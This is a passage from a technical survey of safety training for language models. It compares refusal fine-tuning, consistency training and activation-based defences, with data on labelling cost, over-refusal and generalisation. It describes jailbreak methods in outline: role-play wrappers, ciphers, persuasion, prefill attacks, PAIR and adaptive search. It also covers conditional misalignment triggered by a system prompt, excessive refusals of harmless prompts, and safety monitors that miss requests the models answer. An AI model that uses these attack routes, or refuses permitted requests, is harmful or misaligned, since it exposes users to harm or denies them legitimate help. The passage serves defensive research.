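The reward, however, does not directly measure harm. The entropy at the first position depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. Any preference for refusing must therefore come from the later tokens, where refusals typically follow stock phrases and harmful instructions can continue in many ways. This difference does not always hold. The model that helps users set up illegal betting sites may have a standard set of steps that it gives as predictably as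 any refusal, and SIRL would then reward those steps. OPCT compares such an answer with a fixed model's response to a plain request, and OPSA compares it with a fixed model's response when instructed to refuse, but SIRL uses only the model's confidence. A later section covers cases in which selecting for confidence made a fault worse.

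## How much labelling each route needs

SIRL comes closest of these methods to needing no labels, since nobody marks its 15,000 prompts as harmful or harmless. The other methods that take their training signal from the aligned model still need someone to find harmful prompts and usually to label them, so the term "self-supervised" overstates how much labelling they save. Several of the methods also rely on guard classifiers that other people trained on labelled data.

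The table lists what each method uses from outside the model during training. It leaves out testing, which requires harmful prompts and a judge for every method. The hours for BCT and OPCT are Han and colleagues' totals for three jailbreak runs of each method. The ThinkSafe hours come from Lee and colleagues, cover one small model, and include the time spent generating the answers.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Wrappers | Harmful or harmless tags | Answers from outside | Guard or judge | Compute |
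|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | Yes | Optional | Yes | Usually | Optional | Training on fixed answers |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Generated from rules | Known jailbreaks, added by machine | Inherited from the rules | Yes | A model removes accidental refusals | Training, then a check on every exchange |
| BCT | Yes | Yes | Implied by the choice of prompts | No | Filters the pairs | 0.3 hours |
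| OPCT | Yes | Yes | Implied by the choice of prompts | No | None | 16 hours |
| OPSA | Yes | Some in the prompt set | Yes | No | Rates candidate instructions | New answers throughout training |
| ThinkSafe | Yes | Some in the prompt set | Yes | No | Filters the answers | 3.05 hours |
| SIRL | Unmarked | Optional | No | No | None | New answers throughout training |

For jailbreaks, BCT and OPCT don't need a label on each prompt because the developer takes the requests from a list such as HarmBench, whose makers included each one because it was harmful. In effect, one label covers the whole list. Saying that OPCT needs no labelling also slightly understates what it uses, because its jailbreaks came from public collections made with PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt while a judge scores the target's replies. A judge had therefore helped to produce the wrappers before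 Han and colleagues began training.

### Tagging a prompt and writing its answer

A developer who uses labels to teach a model to refuse the phishing request has to mark the request as harmful and supply a refusal. Using the aligned model as the teacher mostly removes the need to supply refusals. In OPSA, for example, Fu and colleagues train on 40,000 tagged prompts from the SafeChain dataset but use none of its answers, because two short instructions to the teacher replace them.

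Writing simple refusals never took much work, because a model can produce them by the thousand, as GPT-3.5 did for WildJailbreak. The saving is larger for harmless prompts, which each need a different answer, and for reasoning models, whose answers include long chains of thought. SafeChain's answers come from a 70-billion-parameter model, much larger than the models Fu and colleagues trained.

They also trained their five models on those SafeChain answers, which allows a comparison between answers from different sources to prompts from the same tagged collection. Training on the larger model's answers gave an average safety score of 74.5 and a reasoning score of 63.8, compared with 85.7 and 64.8 for ThinkSafe and 89.7 and 67.9 for OPSA. The models' own answers were easier to obtain and also worked better. ThinkSafe's explicit instruction to refuse may account for part of the difference. SafeChain's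 answers were also a weak baseline for at least one model, Qwen3-8B, whose average rate of harmful answers rose from 27.3% to 34.0% after training on them.

A developer may not need many tags either. Fu and colleagues tested different instructions using 96 harmful prompts and 96 to 960 harmless ones. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3-0.6B averaged a safety score of 84.4, compared with 88.2 after training on all 40,000 prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 88.4 and 92.9. In another experiment, they used as few as eight harmful prompts. Across all the prompt set sizes and mixtures they tried on two models, OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe in 46 of 48 cases. This makes sense if the model can already refuse and mostly learns from the tags when to do so.

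The figure of 96 leaves out some labels, however. Fu and colleagues chose the instruction by trying candidates on HarmBench requests and having Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. They also used HarmBench as one of their tests and Llama Guard to judge the test answers. For the 96-prompt runs, they reported whichever stage of training had the best safety score on the test sets. One of those sets, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful prompts, more than three times as many as the training set. A developer with only 96 tagged prompts couldn't have made these choices in the same way.

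ThinkSafe also relies on other people's labels, because Llama Guard 3 learned which answers to reject from labelled examples. Somebody else has already paid for that annotation, so the developer gets the guard's verdicts at almost no cost. This is a good reason to use a guard, but the method shifts some of the labelling to another organisation rather than removing it.

### What people and computers cost

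The human annotation in the dataset papers is easier to compare by number of judgements than by cost. Three people annotated each of the 1,725 exchanges in WildGuard's test set, for a total of 5,175 readings. Assuming one minute per reading, the work would take about 86 hours, though longer exchanges would take more time. Labelling all 86,759 training items the same way would take more than 4,300 hours, which helps to explain why Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 do most of that labelling.

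Much of that reading would be requests for help with fraud, violence or abuse, and answers that provide it. The strain of doing this for weeks isn't captured by the number of readings or an hourly wage. But a developer can spare annotators most of it with either kind of training signal, since WildJailbreak and Constitutional Classifiers also don't need people to label each example. Annotators' welfare is therefore a good reason to use machine-written data, but only a weak reason to prefer the aligned model as the teacher.

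The best-documented human effort in this field is the estimated 4,720 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype. Those hours went into testing, so they don't show how much work it takes to write the rules or check the data generated from them. Fu and colleagues call curated harmful prompts scarce and expensive, and note that existing sets have hundreds or thousands of them, but don't give a price per prompt. Their description fits prompts that people write and check better than it fits generated ones, since GPT-4 wrote 50,050 for WildJailbreak.

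Computing costs are easier to find. Han and colleagues list their training runs in three experiments, with wall-clock hours and the price a commercial training service charged.

| Experiment | Training on fixed answers | OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2.5 hours, about $9 (six runs) | 48 hours, about $50 (three runs) |
| Missing warnings | 1.1 hours, $7.13 (three runs) | 47.6 hours, $23.58 (three runs) |
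| Jailbreaks | 0.3 hours, no price given (three runs) | 16 hours, about $2 (three runs) |

For missing warnings, the paper also lists a more expensive set of runs on fixed answers, at $47.94. The table uses the cheaper set, which appears to match the single pass through the data that the paper describes. The prices exclude the processors that Han and colleagues used on a shared university cluster, so the $2 for jailbreaks is probably too low. Running time is a poor guide to price, since one OPCT run on missing warnings took about 30 hours and cost $1.73.

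At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, even the $50 for sycophancy would pay for only two and a half hours of annotation. For models of this size, the cost of OPCT depends much more on how the developer obtains the prompts than on computing. This could change for a much larger model, where each new answer costs more to generate and score.

In the jailbreak experiment, testing took about 72 hours, including training the attackers, running the attacks and checking the models' other abilities. All the BCT and OPCT training took about 16 hours. The list doesn't include human work, because Han and colleagues took their requests and jailbreaks from public collections. Anyone defending against a kind of harm that no public collection covers would have to pay for that work.

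### Harmless prompts need labels too

The tags on harmless prompts matter as much as those on harmful ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama models with and without harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Their method needs no plain version of each jailbreak, because it looks for cases where the model sometimes handles the jailbreak correctly. They had each model answer 5,000 harmful jailbreaks 64 times and had three guard classifiers vote on every answer. The harmful rate of a prompt p is

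hr(p) = (number of answers voted harmful) / 64.

Suppose the request for a film scene produces a usable phishing script in 16 of the 64 answers. Its harmful rate is then 0.25, and the other 48 answers are safe. Gupta and colleagues dropped prompts with a rate of 0, which need no correction, and prompts with a rate of 1, which have no safe answer to train on. That left 2,388 prompts for Llama 3 8B and 2,488 for Llama 3.2 3B. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, then trained on either the half with the highest rates or a random half.

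All 5,000 prompts come from the part of WildJailbreak labelled as harmful, although the procedure is described as self-contained. The guards also produced 960,000 verdicts for each model, which would have taken people 16,000 hours at one minute per verdict.

Training on harmful prompts alone cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks to between 1% and 3%, from 11.5% on the larger model and 20.1% on the smaller one. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks from 14–22% to 74–94%. Gupta and colleagues then added one such harmless prompt for every harmful one, each paired with an answer in which the model had complied. The table shows the effect in percentages.

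| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes | Refusals of WildGuard's harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half plus harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |
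| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 20.1 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| Random half plus harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

Refusals increase because, when every jailbreak in the training data asks for something harmful, the model can learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak without considering the request inside it. Further training in general isn't the main cause, since refusals of the lookalikes rose by only 8 to 10 points when Gupta and colleagues trained the larger model on the same number of plain harmless prompts instead.

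Adding harmless lookalikes reduced refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, but raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. Both models became clearly more useful, though they still refused far more of these prompts than before training. On harmful jailbreaks from WildGuard's data, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against the larger model trained on the mixed random half, compared with 3.2% against the untrained model, although the paper describes all three safety results as well below the untrained model's.

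The same remedy worked much better with WildJailbreak, keeping both mistaken refusals and successful attacks below 2%. That dataset has roughly 130,000 harmless examples, while the mixed runs on the larger Llama model used about 1,200. The models and training methods also differ, so the number of harmless examples may not fully explain the gap, but the comparison suggests that having few labels is riskier for harmless examples than for harmful ones.

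The way Gupta and colleagues selected harmless prompts may have made matters worse. They had the model answer each prompt four times and dropped it if all four answers were refusals. The larger model refused about 9% of the prompts all four times. Its overall refusal rate was 17.5%, so if refusals occurred at random, only about one prompt in a thousand would have been refused four times. The model evidently refused certain harmless prompts almost every time, and the filter removed these prompts, which would have been the most useful for training.

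### Matched pairs on either side of a boundary

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar gap among harmful prompts. They told Qwen3-8B to refuse each prompt, much as ThinkSafe does. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no refusal that WildGuard accepted. Dropping those prompts might remove the hardest examples. They retried the failures, with firmer instructions if necessary, and only 79 prompts still lacked an accepted refusal.

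Their main interest is in boundaries within a single topic. A civics tutor, for example, might have to refuse requests for political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused only 9.47% of the political requests that the policy prohibited, so BCT would have had very few refusals to copy. Existing guards may not cover such requests either. Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not persuasion.

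Training on refusals alone again made the model refuse too much. With the retried examples included, refusals of the unwanted political requests rose to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

López-Ávila and colleagues therefore built matched pairs of prompts in three steps:

1. A generator takes a political prompt and writes two new ones on the same subject. One asks for facts or an explanation, and the other for propaganda or targeted persuasion. In one pair, the first prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the second asks for a text condemning its conduct as malicious.
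2. The target model answers both. It receives an instruction to refuse the second prompt and no special instruction for the first.
3. Training uses cross-entropy to teach the refusals. On the harmless prompts, it uses a KL loss to keep the student close to a frozen copy of the original model.

Nobody writes answers to the prompts, but each prompt still has a label because the generator is told which side of the boundary to write for. The labels depend on a contestable policy. Many people would regard harsh criticism of a border agency as ordinary political speech, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that the boundary has to be chosen and justified for each deployment.

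Adding 4,986 harmless prompts from these pairs cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16% on 1,539 held-out pairs, but it also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones. No guard had checked the answers to the 4,986 added prompts, so the benefit didn't depend on filtering those answers.

The held-out pairs came from an earlier version of the same generator, and the team hadn't fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training prompts. The improvement is still much larger than the differences of up to 6.5 points they found when they retrained with another random seed.

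The benefit was limited to the boundary the pairs covered. In a later test with a checked version of the harmless prompts, wrongful refusals on the held-out pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. Reducing general over-refusal required other harmless data, and the source of the answers in that data mattered. In one comparison on nearly identical prompts, XSTest refusals were 15.2% with answers from an outside dataset and 5.2% with the target model's own checked answers. The outside answers hadn't gone through the same check, so some of the improvement may come from checking. The comparison still supports using the model's own answers to harmless prompts, provided someone has labelled the prompts as harmless.

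### A comparison at equal cost

Let a be the cost of finding and tagging a prompt, b the cost of obtaining an answer from outside, and N the number of prompts. If c₁ is the computing cost of training on fixed answers and c₂ that of an on-policy method, the totals are

labelled answers: N(a + b) + c₁

the model's own answers: Na + c₂.

Both methods include the cost of tagging, so the second is cheaper only if Nb is greater than c₂ − c₁. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, which used 14,222 pairs, OPCT cost about $15 more per run than training on fixed answers. OPCT would be cheaper overall if each outside answer cost more than about a tenth of a cent. No person could write answers at that price, but a cheap model might be able to write short refusals.

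This calculation assumes that both methods produce equally good defences from the same prompts, which nobody has established. Han and colleagues compare OPCT only with training on fixed answers from the same model. Fu and colleagues use the same prompt collection for OPSA and the methods they compare it with, but don't give each method the same budget.

A fair test would start from one model and one pool of untagged prompts, and give each method the same budget to cover tags, wrappers, answers, computing and the choice of settings. Either every method or none could use a guard trained on outside labels. Refusal fine-tuning should be tested with refusals from outside and with refusals from the current model, to separate the value of fresh answers from that of on-policy training. The test would compare attack success at the same rate of over-refusal, with budgets large enough for 100, 1,000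 and 10,000 tagged prompts. If OPCT or OPSA had lower attack success at every budget, the extra computing would be worth paying for. If ordinary refusal training did as well when the money saved on computing went to more tagged prompts, especially harmless ones, using the aligned model would save its developer very little.

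## Protection against attacks absent from training

The result of such a test would depend on which attacks it included, because an attack can be new to a defence in three ways. Suppose a model has learned to refuse film scenes that contain phishing scripts. A film scene with instructions for building a weapon would change the subject, and a phishing request written in cipher would change the format. An adaptive attacker would study how the defence responds and keep changing the prompt until one version got past it.

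Several of the results above test defences on new subjects but not on new kinds of attack. For example, Han and colleagues' fixed jailbreaks wrapped unseen HarmBench requests in the kind of role-play used in training. Han and colleagues also tested a learning attacker that adapted its attacks, as did the people who attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

A model can resist one wrapper around a harmful request and fail against another. Luo and Han found that three well-known personas almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried templates that disguise a request as something else, with 36 attempts per request. The best template succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. With the same number of attempts, 8% of the plain requests succeeded on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4.

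### Refusal training on plain requests

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training against new wrappers. They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 on plain harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The larger of their two datasets had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones.

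Wang and colleagues then tried plain harmful requests and four wrappers: templates shared online, a cipher-style frame, a grammatical rewording and persuasive arguments. They first took only each model's most likely answer, then sampled up to 128 answers per attack and counted the attack as a failure if at least one was safe. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the smaller model. The last column shows the effect of their remedy, described below.

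| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, 8 answers | Refusal training, 64 answers | Remedy, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Online templates | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Cipher-style frame | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Grammatical rewording | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but that refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out. This is a generous reading. If a model gives a safe answer with probability s each time, at least one of N answers is safe with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. With N = 64, a model that answers safely one time in twenty (s = 0.05) would pass this test 96% of the time, although an attacker would get through on nearly every try. The test does show that the model can produce safe answers to most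 of these attacks, which further training could reinforce.

More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, the attack success rate against the smaller model fell from 66% to 50% for the grammatical rewording, but rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for the templates and from 84% to 92% for persuasion.

They explain the failures with a standard result about learning under changed conditions. Informally,

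error on new attacks ≤ error in training + d + λ,

where d is the distance between the training prompts and the new attacks in the model's internal representations, and λ is the error that remains whatever the training. Refusal training makes the first term small. But in their plots of the refusal-trained model's representations, the wrapped attacks were mixed up with ordinary requests instead of lying near the plain harmful ones, so d remained large.

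Their remedy is to train on reasoning as well as refusals:

1. GPT-4o receives a harmful request together with written guidelines, which tell it to reason in several steps and rate the safety of each. It writes out its reasoning and a refusal.
2. One model discards reasoning that departs from the guidelines, and Llama Guard 3 checks that the answer refuses.
3. The student learns to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone.

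The average attack success rate across the four wrappers fell from 61% to 16% on the smaller model and from 69% to 15% on the larger one. Persuasion succeeded 80% of the time when a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, compared with 44% when GPT-4o wrote it. Extra guidelines on matters such as the user's intent lowered these rates to 42% and 30%, respectively.

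The refusal training in this experiment was also much weaker than a large developer's. Against Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B, only 2% of the templates, 21% of the rewordings and 32% of the persuasive attacks succeeded. The remedy lowered these figures to 1%, 6% and 26%, while circuit breakers lowered them to 0%, 2% and 4%. Circuit breakers are also trained with labels, but without examples of particular attacks, so labels can protect against new wrappers. Much of the weakness Wang and colleagues found probably comes from using labels only to teach short refusals.

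### Updating a defence from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues argue in *Rapid Response* (2024) that a developer may not have to stop every new attack in advance if it can update its defences quickly. They had a language model write many variants of each jailbreak they had observed, then trained an input classifier on the variants. Using only one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, they reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to those observed and more than 15 for less similar ones.

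In later tests by Wang and colleagues, PAIR, the attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt, succeeded 68% of the time against their smaller reasoning model and 58% against the larger. Most of the successful prompts built a fictional role or scenario, so the researchers put a guideline about this in front of every query. Success fell to 14% and 4% without retraining. The same guideline helped the models with ordinary refusal training much less, with success staying at 96% against one and falling from 94% to 84% against the other. Such a guideline might also make a model refuse honest screenwriters, so a developer would have to measure over-refusal again after each update.

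However, updating a defence to cover one attack may do little against the next. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaSteer, an existing method that learns to shift a model's activations towards refusal on harmful prompts. The paper trained it for the open model Mistral 7B on a growing set of attack families and measured harm on the StrongREJECT scale, here from 0 to 100. After training on one family, the average score for the other five was 32, compared with 59 without a defence. Adding a second family to the training set cut that family's score from 36 to 2, and adding a third cut the third family's score from 24 to 4. The average for the families still missing from training stayed at about 30.

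The value of quick updates therefore depends on how much harm an attack does before someone notices it. A few days' delay might be tolerable if the attack produces phishing scripts, but even one successful attack could be too many if it produces instructions that help someone build a weapon.

### Six threats and four training targets

Consistency training could in principle do better, because a model that has learned to ignore the text around a request might ignore unfamiliar text too. Gautam and colleagues tested this idea on an unusually wide range of threats. They compared BCT and ACT with two new methods, which match other parts of the model's internal state on the clean and wrapped prompts:

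- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside each layer's MLP, the part that transforms each token's numbers separately. The loss is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b).
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each of the two sets of weights to their midpoint.

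The study covers four threats besides sycophancy and jailbreaks. In a persona attack, a list of innocent-looking facts about a person leads the model to answer as that person. A prefill attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Under repeated rejection, a user dismisses every answer for 20 turns, and Gemma models begin to write text that resembles distress. In conditional misalignment, a model has learned harmful behaviour in fine-tuning but shows it mainly under a particular system prompt.

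The table gives one measure for each threat, as a percentage. The sycophancy and jailbreak results are averages over five models, the prefill attack results are averages over two, and the range for conditional misalignment covers three.

| Threat and measure | None | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: remaining effect of a hint | 100 | 78 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks: ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | 35 | 36 | unclear | 37 | 27 |
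| Persona facts: harmful personas adopted | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Prefill: extra compliance caused by the attack | 44 | 0 | 65 | 0 (with BCT) | 41 |
| Repeated rejection: highly distressed answers at turn 20 | 62 | 0 | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Conditional misalignment: misaligned answers with the trigger | 29–40 | near 0 | not run | not run | not run |

ACT's jailbreak result is unclear because the paper's text says ACT matched AttCT, but the appendix says the jailbreak experiments did not include ACT. AttCT's average also includes a model that training made more vulnerable. Attack success on ClearHarm fell from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but rose from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B.

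The persona experiment tests new subjects in a wrapper seen in training. All the training facts described Hitler, and 43 of the 44 test personas were new. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of them, and training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. However, the 19 training questions included all four test questions, which weakens the result because the model may just have learned how to answer those. The position of the facts in the prompt also matters, as the next section explains.

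For prefill attacks, Gautam and colleagues trained on ClearHarm requests with generated openings and tested on 50 requests from another collection. BCT reduced the extra compliance from 52% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to zero on Gemma 3 27B. Fifty attacks are too few to rule out a low success rate, since attacks that succeed 6% of the time would produce no successes in about one such test in twenty. This version of BCT also included light training on refusals from a public dataset, so its training signal didn't come only from the aligned model.

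The repeated-rejection test used new requests but applied the same kind of pressure as training. BCT eliminated highly distressed answers at turn 20 on both open-ended requests and trick mathematics puzzles. The three activation-level methods made such answers more common on the open-ended requests, and raised the average distress score on the puzzles from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1 out of 10. Gautam and colleagues explain that a long conversation contains earlier answers and rejections that have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so matching activations gives the model no useful target.

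Gautam and colleagues also gave the model a command to delete itself, and training usually made the model use it less often. The untrained model used the command in 42% of the open-ended conversations and 47% of those about puzzles. The activation-level methods lowered these rates slightly in five of six cases, although the paper says these methods matched or exceeded the original rates. BCT lowered the rates to 2% and 0%, respectively.

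The conditional misalignment experiment comes closest to testing new wrappers. A developer who fine-tunes on harmful data can add a system prompt that describes the harmful trait, which ties much of the trait to that prompt. Restoring the prompt later brings the trait back. Gautam and colleagues used the model's answers without the prompt as BCT targets for the same questions with it. Training on at most 200 pairs per model reduced misaligned answers to almost zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt that were absent from training produced misaligned answers at most 4% of the time on the three datasets tested. A generic prompt that asked for malice still produced them more often than that on two of the datasets.

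### Training on one threat and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B against one threat and tested it on others, where the attack takes an entirely different form. All values in the table are percentages except the distress score, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Training | Sycophancy: remaining effect of a hint | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | Distress score on puzzles | Extra compliance after a prefill |
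|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 49 | 4.50 | 52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 4 | 47 | 5.91 | 34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 42 | 51 | 0.81 | 34 |
| BCT on repeated rejection | 94 | 87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 40 |

Training on jailbreaks with BCT more than halved the effect of sycophantic hints and brought the distress score below 1, but it didn't reduce jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learns to resist misleading context more steadily, but that should have helped against jailbreaks too. Some of the improvement may come from further training of any kind, since ordinary instruction tuning alone lowered the distress score to 3.20.

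The 87% in the last row may be mislabelled. The main text reports it as the attack success rate and concludes that a model trained to stay calm and keep engaging also engages with dangerous requests. An appendix table reports the same 87% as the share of harmful requests refused, up from 49%, which would be a large improvement. The appendix is probably right, because it discusses the result in detail and compares it with five other versions of the model, but the figure is too uncertain to support either conclusion.

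In their post about the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat the claim that this training weakens refusals. They also say they cherry-picked the methods they compared, so the table is better evidence that protection can transfer than that it usually does.

### Simulating jailbroken states

Chen and colleagues try to cover new wrappers without using any jailbreaks in training. They start from 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, half of which lie close to the boundary with harmful requests. The method draws on both training signals, since labels separate the two groups and the aligned model's activations when it refuses provide the target. It has four steps:

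1. They add vectors to the model's activations in an early layer and search for ones that change a later layer strongly and consistently across prompts, while differing from one another. On Llama 3 8B, an average of 148 out of 512 such vectors made the model comply with a given harmful request.
2. They create a simulated jailbroken state h = h_refusal + R·v, where h_refusal is the activation for a request the model refuses, v is one of the vectors and R sets its strength.
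3. A small network learns a function f that is high for refusals and flat around harmless prompts. Training alternates between finding simulated states where f has little slope and making it steeper there.
4. When the model is in use, the defence repeats the update h ← h + η∇f(h) 20 times, where η is the step size. This moves jailbroken states uphill towards refusal. Harmless ones should hardly move, because f is nearly flat around them.

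Chen and colleagues tested the defence on six real attack families, all of which were new wrappers. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the six families, followed by the percentage of harmless boundary prompts from OR-Bench that the model refused.

| Model | No defence | Simulated states | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 / 7.4 | 4.0 / 16.6 | 3.9 / 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 / 1.7 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 5.4 / 83.3 |
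| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 / 4.6 | 4.5 / 23.3 | 5.7 / 35.5 |

Ten of the 18 individual attack scores are below 5, and the highest is 7.1. On Mistral, AlphaSteer needed examples of all six families to reach an average of 5.9. The defence therefore works on these real attacks, although it makes the models refuse about a sixth to a quarter of the boundary prompts. Circuit breakers did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but they too have high refusal rates.

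Chen and colleagues attribute the result to coverage, meaning that the simulated states come to occupy the same regions as real jailbreaks. For each attack family, they find the ten main directions in which the real activations vary. The coverage of a simulated state h is

‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖²,

where P keeps only the part of h that lies along those directions. If h is (3, 4) and the real attacks vary only along the first axis, the coverage is 9/25, or 0.36. They report the average for the 20 simulated states that score highest.

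Coverage rose during training as attack scores fell. When Chen and colleagues removed the search for hard cases, coverage stayed low and the defence improved less. This fits their explanation, but the measure can't show that the simulated states surround the real attacks. All 20 states could lie along just one of the ten directions and still score 1. Chen and colleagues call coverage an interpretive proxy rather than a formal causal proof.

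They also expect their method to have trouble with ciphers and other encoded text, which may produce activations that adding a vector can't easily reach. None of the six attack families tests this. There may be a limit to how well any defence of this kind can separate attacks from harmless prompts. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plotted the internal representations of seven attack families in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they occupied different regions and partly overlapped with harmless prompts. Where the overlap is real, a function of the activations can't be steep for attacks and flat for harmless requests. But the plots show only three dimensions, so the groups could still be separate in the full representation.

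### Adaptive attackers and a shared test

Adaptive testing has overturned many published claims about defences. Chen and colleagues tested their defended Mistral model this way, running an automated search directly against it for text to add to the prompt. The StrongREJECT score rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when the search also looked for states that f corrects only weakly. Both scores are far below the undefended model's 63.3, but the test covered only one type of attack on one model.

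None of the experiments in this section puts a defence trained on labels and one trained by consistency against the same adaptive attacker. Luo and Han's rules for comparing attacks would be a good starting point. They set a maximum number of queries for each group of attacks, and a request counts as broken if any variant or repetition within that budget succeeds. An attack with more variants therefore gets fewer repetitions of each. They also measure how useful the defended model remains. Their own experiments cover guards and changes to the prompt, but the same rules could govern the equal-cost test proposed earlier, which compares retrained models at the same rate of over-refusal. Five additions would extend that test to unfamiliar attacks:

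1. Train a guard classifier on the same labels as the retrained models.
2. Include harmless prompts in wrappers absent from training when measuring over-refusal.
3. Measure attack success separately for new subjects in known wrappers and for known subjects in new wrappers.
4. Train an adaptive attacker against each defence, with the same access and number of queries.
5. Give each defence the same few examples of successful attacks and the same budget for an update, then attack again with fresh prompts.

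The test would need more requests than most of these studies use. If each defence faced a separate sample, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one would require roughly 435 requests per defence, whereas Luo and Han used 100.

If models trained on their own answers resisted new wrappers and adaptive attackers better, the aligned model would provide protection that labelled answers don't with the same resources. If the labelled defences did worse at first but caught up after the update, the choice would depend mainly on how quickly a developer can detect a new attack.

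## What each signal fails to detect

A defence can fail on a harmful request made in plain words, as well as on one hidden in a new wrapper. A plain request can get through because the labels leave out that kind of harm or because the aligned model has never refused it. The table sets out the four possible cases.

| | The aligned model refuses the plain request | The aligned model complies with the plain request |
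|---|---|---|
| The labels cover the harm | Labels or the model can teach refusal | Only labels can teach refusal |
| The labels leave it out | Only the model can teach refusal | Neither can |

In the refuse-or-comply example, the reference has so far refused the plain phishing request with probability 0.95. Suppose instead that it complies with probability 0.80, just as the student does with the film scene. The KL divergence is then

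0.20 ln(0.20/0.20) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.80) = 0,

and the student learns nothing. The label "refuse" still gives a loss of 1.61. Most of the political requests that López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse belong here.

If the labels leave out phishing but the reference refuses it with probability 0.95, the label loss has no term for phishing, while the KL divergence is still 1.34. This advantage is limited because consistency training also needs the phishing request in its training set, and developers usually take requests from lists of known harms, which may have the same gaps as the labels. To benefit, a developer would have to wrap requests from a broad, unsorted collection and use the reference's behaviour to decide which ones to refuse.

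Labels can protect against harms slightly beyond those they cover, as Zou and colleagues found with circuit breakers. If neither the labels nor the aligned model covers a harm, someone has to find it another way, as Sangfor did by monitoring live traffic.

### Requests that guards and models both miss

If the gaps in the two signals were unrelated, a guard trained on labels would catch many of the requests that the aligned model wrongly answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Gemma 4 31B tried each version eight times, and complying at least once counted as answering. It answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Most of the extra answers were harmful even when graded against the original request.

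Karne set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives approximate counts for the indirect versions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Guard | Model refuses, guard flags | Model refuses, guard misses | Model answers, guard flags | Model answers, guard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 227 | 14 | 326 |
| Qwen3Guard | 169 | 138 | 88 | 252 |
| WildGuard | 193 | 114 | 160 | 180 |
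| gpt-oss-safeguard | 193 | 114 | 187 | 153 |

Users receive harmful answers only to the requests in the last column. The guards flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Combining two monitors hardly helped once Karne held the pair to the same 1% false-alarm rate.

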